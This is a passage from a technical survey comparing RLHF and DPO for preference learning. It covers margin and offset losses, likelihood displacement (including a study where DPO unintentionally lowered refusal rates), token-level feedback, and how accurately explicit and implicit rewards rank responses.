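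| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 0 to 3 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The gains from the margin term were small and mostly on the pairs that were already easiest. Larger margins slightly reduced accuracy on near-ties, so training on preference strength does not necessarily help with small gaps. They also pushed reward scores toward two extremes, which worried Meta's researchers because PPO can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin term for Llama 3 because it helped less as the dataset grew.

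NVIDIA got better results from the scaled loss than from the standard or margin loss. Its annotators graded each preference in HelpSteer2-Preference on a six-point scale with no option for a tie. Reward models trained from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 91.5% on RewardBench with the standard loss, 91.5% with the margin loss and 92.7% with the scaled loss. When the researchers started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%, in the same order.

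DPO can use the same losses, with implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores. NVIDIA trained three DPO versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model and tested them on benchmarks that GPT-4 Turbo judged:

| DPO loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

The scaled version beat the standard one on all three benchmarks, but the differences on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard are well within the margin of error. The researchers also used a KL setting of 0.01 for the standard loss and 0.001 for the other two losses.

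Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, give a clearer case for using strength in DPO. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset from the margin:

$$-\log \sigma(m - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha \log\big(\text{score}(y_w) - \text{score}(y_l)\big).$$

The scores can come from people or an automatic classifier, and $\alpha$ sets how much they count. If labellers perceive rewards with the Gumbel errors that underlie the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(m - \Delta)$ is the probability that the perceived reward gap exceeds $\Delta$, whereas ordinary DPO uses the probability that it exceeds 0.

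With $\alpha = 1$, a score difference of 1 gives an offset of 0, so the pair has the ordinary DPO loss. A difference of 6, the largest possible on a seven-point scale, gives an offset of 1.79 and a starting weight of 0.86. Differences below 1 give a negative offset, which lowers the starting weight below 0.5.

Amini and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They ran DPO and ODPO with many values of $\beta$ and kept the runs that no other run beat on both sentiment and closeness to the original model. ODPO produced all of these runs when trained on 5,000 preference pairs, 66% on 7,500 and all on 10,000. In a second test, on toxic text, DPO barely reduced toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while ODPO cut it nearly in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO largely caught up.

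The third test used human scores for summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summaries to DPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. Each figure is based on 100 posts, so only the 62% is distinguishable from chance. Information about preference strength seems most useful when data is scarce and an automatic scorer measures strength consistently.

Human annotators agreed only moderately on the direction and strength of preferences, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 before NVIDIA removed outlying annotations. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) explores a cheaper way to set each margin, using the reward model's confidence instead of asking annotators. These margins can't add information about preference strength that the reward model hasn't already learned.

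### Small gaps and falling probabilities

Comparisons can reveal preferences that ratings miss. NVIDIA's annotators also rated each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

Many of these slight preferences never reach training. NVIDIA excluded the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero, and Meta filtered out pairs with similar responses before training the Llama 3 reward model. Near-ties also become more common as models improve. Over Meta's 14 weekly batches for Llama 2, the share of pairs with the weakest grade rose sharply. Reward models are less accurate on near-ties, as the table of margins shows, so RLHF doesn't handle small gaps easily either.

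DPO has an additional problem, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call likelihood displacement. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Compare the worked example with another policy that has the same loss:

| | Reference model | Worked example | Displaced policy |
|---|---|---|---|
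| Log-probability of the polite response | −45 | −42 | −47 |
| Log-probability of the curt response | −36 | −38 | −43 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The displaced policy is about seven times less likely than the reference model to write the polite response. Since all probabilities sum to 1, other responses must have become more likely. The displacement is harmless if those responses are similar to the polite one, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if they are much worse.

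They first produced the effect in a very simple setting, where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected token. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that became more likely included "Maybe", "No" and "Never". These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten runs.

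A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and has another list for each token. It scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A DPO update moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list.

Suppose each list has only two entries, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis. Let "No" be (−1, 0), "Never" (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" (1, 0). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction of the update is "No" minus "Never", which is (0.5, −1). A step of that size changes the score of "Never" by −1.75, of "No" by −0.5 and of "Yes" by +0.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as intended, but only the score of "Yes" rises, because moving away from an emphatic refusal is partly a move toward agreement.

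For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings over all the tokens of the preferred and the rejected response. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

The score is high when the two sums point in similar directions and the rejected response's sum is large. The researchers sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by this score, trained models on groups of 512 pairs, and measured how the probability of the preferred responses changed. It fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores.

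Pal and colleagues (2024), who proposed the variant DPO-Positive, suggested that displacement comes from pairs with nearly identical wording. Razin and colleagues sorted pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, and found that it did not predict displacement. Displacement therefore depends on how similar the responses are in the model's internal representation. Two refusals can be similar in this sense even if they share few words.

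In a safety experiment, this made models refuse unsafe prompts much less often. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt. They labelled refusals as better and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. In more than 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to teach the model to refuse. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

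The pairs came from the models being trained, so stale data from other models can't explain the result. Raheja and Pochhi attribute displacement to offline data, which fits in the narrower sense that the set of pairs stayed fixed. With online training, the policy's harmful answers would get low scores or unfavourable labels as they began to appear. PPO includes this feedback, which gives RLHF an advantage on similar responses, provided that the reward model gives the new answers low scores.

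### Ways to limit displacement

The most effective remedy in the safety experiment was to filter the training pairs. Keeping only the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models also avoided the problem.

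Another remedy is to add a supervised loss on the preferred response, which directly trains the policy to make that response more likely. This prevented the drop in refusals but improved refusals less than filtering did. Meta added such a term to the DPO loss for Llama 3.

DPO-Positive puts a penalty inside the loss that applies only when the preferred response has become less likely than under the reference model:

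$$-\log \sigma\Big(m - \beta\lambda \max\big(0,\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)\Big).$$

In the worked example, the preferred response has gained probability, so the loss stays at 0.47. Under the displaced policy, the preferred response's log-probability has dropped by 2, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$ the penalty is 1 and the loss rises to 0.97. Lambert mentions two other variants, Cal-DPO and AlphaPO, that address the same problem.

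Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, so displacement is probably often harmless there. Lambert says its practical impact is not well known. The risk is greatest when a model already behaves mostly as intended and both responses in a pair are of the same kind, as is the case when a team is trying to teach small distinctions.

### Feedback on parts of a response

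A single label for a whole response doesn't identify the sentence that decided it. There is an argument that DPO can work this out anyway. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its implicit reward is too:

$$\beta\, d_{\pi_\theta}(x,y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Each term can serve as the credit for one token, and Rafailov and colleagues developed this view in a 2024 follow-up to the original DPO paper. If invented deadlines appear often in rejected responses and rarely in preferred ones, training should lower the terms for those tokens in particular.

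When two responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel out of the margin, so the pair trains the policy only from the point where the responses diverge.

But the label constrains only each response's total log-ratio. In the worked example, the polite response has a log-ratio of +3. That could be +4 for the apology and −1 for an invented deadline, or +1 and +2, and the loss would be 0.47 in both cases. Within a pair, every token of the rejected response gets the same downward weight, including tokens in good sentences. The model can learn to separate the good parts from the bad only from many other pairs.

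Standard RLHF has the same limitation. The value model spreads the reward model's single score over the tokens without any information about which sentence the labeller disliked.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) changed the labels themselves. For long answers to questions, annotators marked the passages with errors and the type of each error. The researchers trained one reward model to score short segments for relevance, repetition and coherence, another to score sentences for factual accuracy, and a third to score the whole answer for completeness. PPO then received each score at the end of the segment it applied to.

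The placement of the rewards matters because PPO credits a token with the rewards that come after it. If the second of three sentences contains a false claim, the penalty comes at the end of that sentence and doesn't count against the third. Adjusting the weights of the three rewards also changed the kind of answer the policy wrote. The method outperformed RLHF that used a single score per response, on these answers and in a separate test on reducing toxic text.

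Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes this kind of feedback as a richer signal that is harder to collect and that developers seldom use extensively. The extra effort may be modest, though, since marking the liked and disliked passages added 9% to annotation time in the 2025 study of text spans described earlier.

Pairing each disliked passage with its rewrite, as that study did, gives DPO local feedback without changing its loss. Llama 3's annotators did something similar by hand, editing the preferred response to some prompts to improve it, which produced a ranking of edited, chosen and rejected responses. The text before an edit is the same in both responses and cancels in the DPO loss, so the update concentrates on the edit and what follows it. The model's internal representations of the two responses may also be very similar, so a team that relies on edits should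 check whether training is lowering the probability of the preferred responses.

Another approach gives each token's log-ratio its own weight. A weight of 0 removes a token from the loss, and a weight above 1 emphasizes it. For Llama 3, Meta removed special formatting tokens from the loss because they occur in both responses and made DPO less stable. Weights based on annotators' marks could focus the update on the sentence they disliked. However, the weighted sum is no longer the implicit reward from DPO's original derivation, so the loss no longer follows exactly from the RLHF objective.

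*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) controls how far the policy drifts from the reference model at each token, but it learns from preference labels for whole responses, not individual tokens.

### Feedback on separate qualities

Preferences about a single quality are easier to collect, since annotators can rate each response on several qualities, but they don't necessarily improve the overall reward. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a reward model trained on ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity scored 92.4% on RewardBench, while one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0%.

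Written explanations did not help either. The same annotators explained their preferences, and the researchers trained models to write such an explanation before naming the better of two responses. These models scored 88.1%, while models that only named the better response scored 90.0%. The dataset was small, with fewer than 7,000 pairs, and the explanations had no fixed structure.

Separate scores are more useful when qualities conflict, because RLHF can combine them by any rule during training. For Llama 2, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. PPO used the safety score if the prompt came from a set that might provoke unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta could have changed this rule without collecting new labels.

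Standard DPO needs the qualities combined before training, in the choice of which response wins. A multi-objective variant called MODPO, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, relaxes this. Suppose the overall reward is $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, with $r_1$ for politeness and $r_2$ for accuracy. If the implicit reward represents this sum, the politeness gap within a pair is the margin minus the weighted accuracy gap, divided by $w_1$. The loss for a politeness label is then

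$$-\log \sigma\Big(\frac{m - w_2\,[r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l)]}{w_1}\Big).$$

When both weights are 0.5 and the more polite response scores 1 point lower on accuracy, the loss at the start of training is 0.31, compared with 0.69 if the two responses were equally accurate. Training then pushes the policy toward the more polite response about half as strongly. The accuracy gap acts as an offset, much like the one in ODPO. The method is less simple than DPO because it needs a separate reward model for accuracy, and changing the weights means training the policy again.

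POLPO, the 2026 method for code described earlier, does not need weights for different criteria, because it does not rank two programs when each is better in a different respect.

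## How accurately each method's learned reward ranks responses

RLHF and DPO both learn a reward from preference labels, RLHF in a separate model and DPO in the policy itself. When researchers train both on the same labels, RLHF's reward model usually ranks unseen responses more accurately than DPO, especially when their wording differs from the training data. DPO can do better when the reward model is too weak to represent what people prefer. There is little evidence on whether either method is more accurate when people only slightly prefer one response.

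### What ranking accuracy measures

Held-out ranking accuracy is the share of pairs outside the training data in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. A tie counts as half, and guessing gives 50%. In the earlier worked example, the polite response has the higher implicit reward, so DPO ranks that pair correctly.

Ranking accuracy is a crude measure of sensitivity to subtle differences. A pair counts as correct if the preferred response scores higher, whether by 0.01 or by 5, and the average mixes easy pairs with hard ones. Suppose 95% of people agree on half of the test pairs and 55% agree on the other half, and each pair has one label. A perfect reward would score 75%, because some labels go against the majority. A reward that was perfect on the clear pairs but guessed on the close ones would score 72.5%, only 2.5 points lower.

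Reward accuracy is also easy to confuse with a measure that ignores the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, without comparing either probability to the reference model's. The policy in the worked example fails this test because it is still more likely to write the curt response, even though its implicit reward ranks the two responses correctly.

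Models trained with either method ranked responses poorly. Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and the DPO versions of Zephyr and Tülu 2 all had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. On one of these, AlpacaFarm, their accuracy was 40–42%, or 53–54% after adjusting for response length. Perfectly optimizing the RLHF or DPO objective would typically have given 93–99% without the adjustment.

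Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the reference model. If its log-probability for the rejected response is higher than for the preferred one by $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on that pair falls to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. In the worked example $c$ is 9, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.34. If $c$ were 50, which is plausible for long responses, the loss would have to fall to 0.007. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs when validation loss was lowest.

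RLHF's optimal policy depends on the reference model in the same way, so these results say little about which method learns the better reward.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early direct comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained explicit and implicit rewards from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on one preference dataset at a time, then tested each reward on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over the three models.

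| Training data | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 71.6 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 63.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5 | 78.8 | 67.9 | 65.4 |

RLHF's explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, usually by a few points.

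Two further tests with Gemma 2B each changed one thing. In one, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but Llama 3 8B models wrote new responses and GPT-4 labelled them. In the other, the rewards were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests. This matters for online DPO, where a reward has to score responses unlike those it was trained on. When Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new pairs for two more rounds of DPO, the explicit reward also produced the better policy.

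Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested changes of wording separately from changes of subject. They trained both kinds of reward from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of maths solutions. To change the wording but keep the meaning, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French and Spanish.

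| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Its own test set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same test set, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Its own test set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

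On a different set of maths solutions, the implicit reward's accuracy fell to chance, while the explicit reward's stayed almost perfect. But after training on chat data, the implicit reward was ten points more accurate than the explicit reward on maths and code. In this study, therefore, the explicit reward was better at handling new wording but not new subjects.

The two studies disagree on some results. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which include maths and code (83.0% against 71.7%). With Chatbot Arena training, the implicit reward was more accurate (73.6% against 62.0%). On UltraFeedback's own test pairs, they found a gap of only 1.7 points, compared with 10.6 in the other study. They tuned each kind of reward separately and gave DPO two passes over the data, so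 the size of the gap may depend on training settings as well as on the models.

In experiments by Razin and colleagues, explicit rewards also separated the two responses in a pair more widely than implicit rewards did. On the UltraFeedback test set, the gap was 1.01 standard deviations of the reward for explicit rewards and 0.81 for implicit rewards. Wider gaps help reinforcement learning, because a policy gets little guidance from a reward that barely varies among its responses.

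### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

An explicit reward model converts the prompt and the complete response into a list of numbers that captures much of their meaning, then computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Training on a preference pair changes the weights, which raises the score of any response whose numbers are closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's, even if it shares no words with either.

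An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens, each with its own weights in the model's last layer. Suppose every response is a single word, only the last layer is trainable, and a label prefers "Yes" to "No". Let the explicit reward model represent "Yes" as (1, 0), "No" as (−1, 0), "Certainly" as (0.9, 0.3) and "Never" as (−0.8, 0.5). One training step moves its weights in the direction (2, 0), and a step of that size raises the score of "Certainly" by 1.8 and lowers that of "Never" by 1.6, although neither word was in the training pair.

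The DPO step changes only the weights for "Yes" and "No", so the difference between the implicit rewards of "Certainly" and "Never" does not change. Razin and colleagues prove that in this simplified setting an implicit reward has 50% accuracy on pairs of unseen words, however long training lasts. An explicit reward can rank these pairs correctly if its representations reflect the words' meaning.

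In longer responses, learning one phrase can lower the reward for a paraphrase, because the probabilities of all possible words at each position sum to one. If training makes "glad" more likely after "I'd be", it can make "happy" less likely, so the reward rises for a polite reply that uses "glad" and falls for a nearly identical one that uses "happy".

Razin and colleagues produced an extreme case of this with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses expressing agreement, labelled as preferred, and four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, which means they almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

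The researchers also tested two other possible causes of the gap. Explicit rewards normally use only the representation of the finished response, whereas implicit rewards use a representation at every token. Implicit rewards also subtract the reference model's log-probability. The gap remained when the researchers trained explicit rewards on the representations at every token, and also when they trained implicit rewards without a reference model.

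DPO's sensitivity to exact words might help when a slight preference is about a recurring phrase, such as "per my last email", but it is a weakness when the preference is about something a writer can express in many ways, such as tact.

### When the models cannot represent the ideal

Differences in accuracy matter more because RLHF and DPO can't always both reach their shared optimum, even with unlimited labels and exact optimization. Shi and colleagues analysed such cases, judging each policy by the RLHF objective with the true reward.

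| What the models can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Both methods reach the best policy |
| The true reward, but not the best policy | RLHF is at least as good and sometimes better |
| The best policy, but not the true reward | DPO is at least as good and sometimes better |
| Neither, with the same set of possible rewards for both methods | RLHF and offline DPO are equal, and online DPO can beat both |
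| Neither, with one method able to represent more rewards than the other | Either method can win |

When the policy is too limited to express the true reward, RLHF can still learn that reward and then search for the policy that earns the most of it. DPO has to fit the labels with the implicit rewards that its policy can express, and the closest fit may belong to a poor policy. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as projecting the true reward onto the set of rewards the policy can express. The result of the projection depends on which pairs the labellers compared.

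Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising A's probability always lowers B's, so the policy can't favour both over C.

Suppose that almost all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A, so DPO raises $\theta$ until the implicit reward gap between A and C matches the true gap of 1. B is the best response, but its probability falls. With $\beta = 1$, the results are as follows, assuming that RLHF's reward model has learned all three rewards:

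| | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| After DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| After RLHF | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO has made the policy worse than it was initially, and its implicit reward ranks A above B although 73% of people would choose B. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, but DPO would have moved the policy in the right direction if most of the comparisons had been between A and B. A real language model is far more flexible than this policy, so the example proves that such a reversal can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

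Gopalan and colleagues also propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which gives each training response an extra adjustable score. These scores absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, and a penalty keeps them from absorbing the rest. After training on UltraFeedback, AuxDPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 32% relative to the starting model, compared with 14% for DPO. This accuracy is computed from the policy's own scores for the two responses, without the reference model. The improvement suggests that ordinary DPO's trouble fitting the reward also matters in full-sized models.

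Online DPO can fall short of RLHF even though it samples new pairs. Shi and colleagues construct a case where this happens despite a sampling rule designed to make DPO's updates resemble those of RLHF.

DPO has the advantage when RLHF's reward model is too limited to detect a difference that the policy could learn. Suppose a small reward model can recognize a polite email but can't detect an invented deadline in it. It gives drafts with and without the invention the same score, so reinforcement learning on those scores can't teach the policy to prefer the accurate draft. A larger policy trained with DPO can learn that preference from the same labels. Such size gaps occur in practice. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, was much smaller than its largest policy.

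*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion earlier for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If no such sum matches the true reward, RLHF has an extra error that stays constant however many labels it gets. DPO's corresponding error is proportional to $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ shrinks it. But a lower $\beta$ also makes DPO more sensitive to chance variation in the labels, so it needs more labels.

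If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF performs the same as offline DPO despite its extra stage. Online DPO can outperform both because it keeps adding preference pairs from the current policy. It can therefore fit the reward most closely on the responses that policy generates, whereas the reward model's fit depends on the original pairs.

Shi and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF with the true reward did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was limited. It also did better when both were limited, which the researchers attribute to a particularly weak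 reward model.

In all these cases, each method finds the best policy it can for its learned reward, so the quality of that reward determines the outcome. This may also explain some of DPO's early successes. Shi and colleagues note that in one experiment where Rafailov and colleagues found DPO ahead of PPO, PPO's reward model started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three epochs.

### Why a reward can be easier to learn than a policy

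In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF often works better than DPO, even though its reward model and the responses that model scores add no information to the labels. They prove that, for any number of labels, RLHF and DPO give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, every optimization is exact and the policy can represent the solution.

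Their preferred explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. For example, it is easier to recognize a tactful email than to write one. A modest number of labels may be enough to learn the simple rule for judging, even if the reward model and the policy have the same architecture. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best for some simple rule, whereas DPO searches all policies.

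Nika and colleagues express a related idea through the number of features each method has to learn. If the reward depends on $d_R$ features and the policy on $d_P$, the errors from $n$ labels are of order

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

DPO's error becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ when $\beta$ is set to about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. With 100,000 labels, 1,000 reward features and 4,000 policy features, the error is 0.1 for RLHF and 0.2 for DPO, ignoring constants. If the policy needed fewer features than the reward, DPO would have the smaller error.

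### The two-token example

Shi and colleagues show that DPO can need many more labels than RLHF even when both models have the same number of features. This is because a policy generates one token at a time, and choosing a good first token depends on what will probably follow.

Suppose a reply has two tokens and can begin with "Sorry" or "Hi", which are equally good in themselves. A good second token earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0. The reference model produces a good second token 80% of the time after "Sorry" but only 20% of the time after "Hi". With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of "Sorry" by $0.8e + 0.2 = 2.37$ and that of "Hi" by $0.2e + 0.8 = 1.34$, before rescaling. The odds of starting with "Sorry" therefore rise by a factor of 1.8. DPO has to learn this shift, while a reward model only has to learn that the two openings are equally good.

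In the full example, the reward for the first token is a weighted sum of $d$ features, but only $k$ of the weights differ from zero. Such a reward is called sparse. A reward model can use this simplicity. The policy's weights combine the reward with the reference model's habits, so all $d$ of them may matter. Shi and colleagues measure the error as the average squared mistake in the reward gap between the two responses in a training pair, and prove that it is

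$$\text{reward model: at most of order } \sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: at least of order } \frac{d}{n}.$$

With 1,000 features, of which 5 matter, and all constants set to 1, the formulas give:

| Labelled pairs | Reward model, upper bound | DPO, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.059 | 0.100 |
| 29,000 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 |

The result guarantees that the reward model is more accurate than DPO only when the upper bound on the reward model's error is below the lower bound on DPO's error. With 1,000 pairs, the reward model is clearly better. Beyond about 29,000 pairs, DPO's lower bound falls below the reward model's upper bound, and the result no longer shows which error is smaller. The real constants would change that threshold. For the trained policy, the upper bound for RLHF shrinks only with the fourth root of $n$, so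 the guaranteed advantage would end sooner, at about 3,000 pairs in this example if one also ignores factors that depend on the data.

The result also assumes that the weights for the second token are already known and that the reward model is trained with a special estimator that pushes unneeded weights to zero. Standard reward-model training does not use this estimator. The difference also disappears if the policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of features of the whole response rather than being built up token by token.

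An experiment with ordinary training gave a similar result. Shi and colleagues trained explicit and implicit rewards from GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels the better response and the safer one separately. With fewer pairs, the explicit reward ranked responses more accurately than the implicit one on both kinds of label. Every model ranked at least 85% of its training pairs correctly, so the gap came mainly from how well the rewards generalized. They ran each setting three times and acknowledge that their models were small.

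### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Gopalan et al. and Shi et al. independently find that RLHF is safer when the policy is too limited. Nika et al., Swamy et al. and Shi et al. expect RLHF to need fewer labels when the reward is simpler than the policy. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) also derives a better guarantee for an objective resembling RLHF than for one resembling DPO, but that guarantee concerns the trained policy and assumes that preferences follow directly from an ideal model's probabilities.

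Razin and colleagues dispute some researchers' suggestion that DPO's implicit rewards are inaccurate because DPO must also learn to write good responses, which is harder than judging them. An implicit reward depends only on how much the policy's probabilities have changed from the reference model's, so a policy can give correct answers a higher reward and still almost never produce them. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 1 requires making correct answers at most about 22,000 times more likely. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy can still fail nearly every time.

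An implicit reward can recognize correct responses even when its policy fails to generate them. One experiment showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training from Pythia 1B, the implicit reward distinguished correct from incorrect routes on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit reward's 98.0%. The same policy did not generate a single correct route.

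Swamy and colleagues' argument is about the quality of the trained policy, so this result doesn't refute it. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of writing good responses could still explain why RLHF sometimes produces better policies. Their experiments suggest that this difficulty doesn't explain why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately, and that the rewards' reliance on exact wording is a better explanation.

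A policy can also perform well where its implicit reward is less accurate. Lin and colleagues found DPO's implicit reward less accurate when the inputs changed from Reddit posts to news articles, but Rafailov and colleagues found that a DPO policy wrote better news summaries than a PPO policy after the same change.

### Accuracy on close pairs

Testing whether RLHF captures slight preferences better than DPO would mean training an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward on the same labels, then comparing their accuracy separately on close and clear pairs. Few studies have done this. Meta's figures for Llama 2, given earlier, are split by the strength of the preference, but they cover only explicit reward models. The comparisons by Lin and colleagues, Razin and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues vary the dataset, the wording or the amount of data, but not the size of the quality gap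 between responses.

The nearest substitute is the part of RewardBench called Chat Hard, which consists of pairs that are difficult to tell apart. Lin and colleagues report these accuracies for Gemma 2B:

| Training data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 35.9% | 37.5% |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 40.4% | 47.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 46.6% | 39.1% |

The implicit reward was more accurate for two of the three training sets. All six accuracies are below 50%, so both kinds of reward often favoured the worse response. Many of these pairs seem to contain a bad answer that looks good on the surface, so they test resistance to misleading features as much as sensitivity to small differences between responses.

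At accuracies near 55%, a proper test would need about 4,800 close pairs for a two-point difference between two rewards to exceed the 95% margin of error, assuming their errors are independent. It would need fewer if both rewards often misranked the same pairs. Even HelpSteer2, which has graded preferences, contains only a little over twice the 4,800 pairs in total, and most of those would be needed for training.

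## How models trained with RLHF and DPO compare

Models trained with PPO against a reward model usually do somewhat better than models trained with DPO on stored pairs. The gap is wide in some tests of code and safety but averages less than one point across a broad set of benchmarks. In chat and maths, DPO can close most or all of the gap by training on new responses from the current policy. Few of these comparisons separate slight preferences from strong ones, so they provide little direct evidence about sensitivity to fine-grained preferences.

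### Early results in favour of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues published the first comparison in 2023 and found that DPO performed better. In their film review test, a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure each policy's reward at a given KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Both methods optimize the same objective, so PPO must have optimized it less well.

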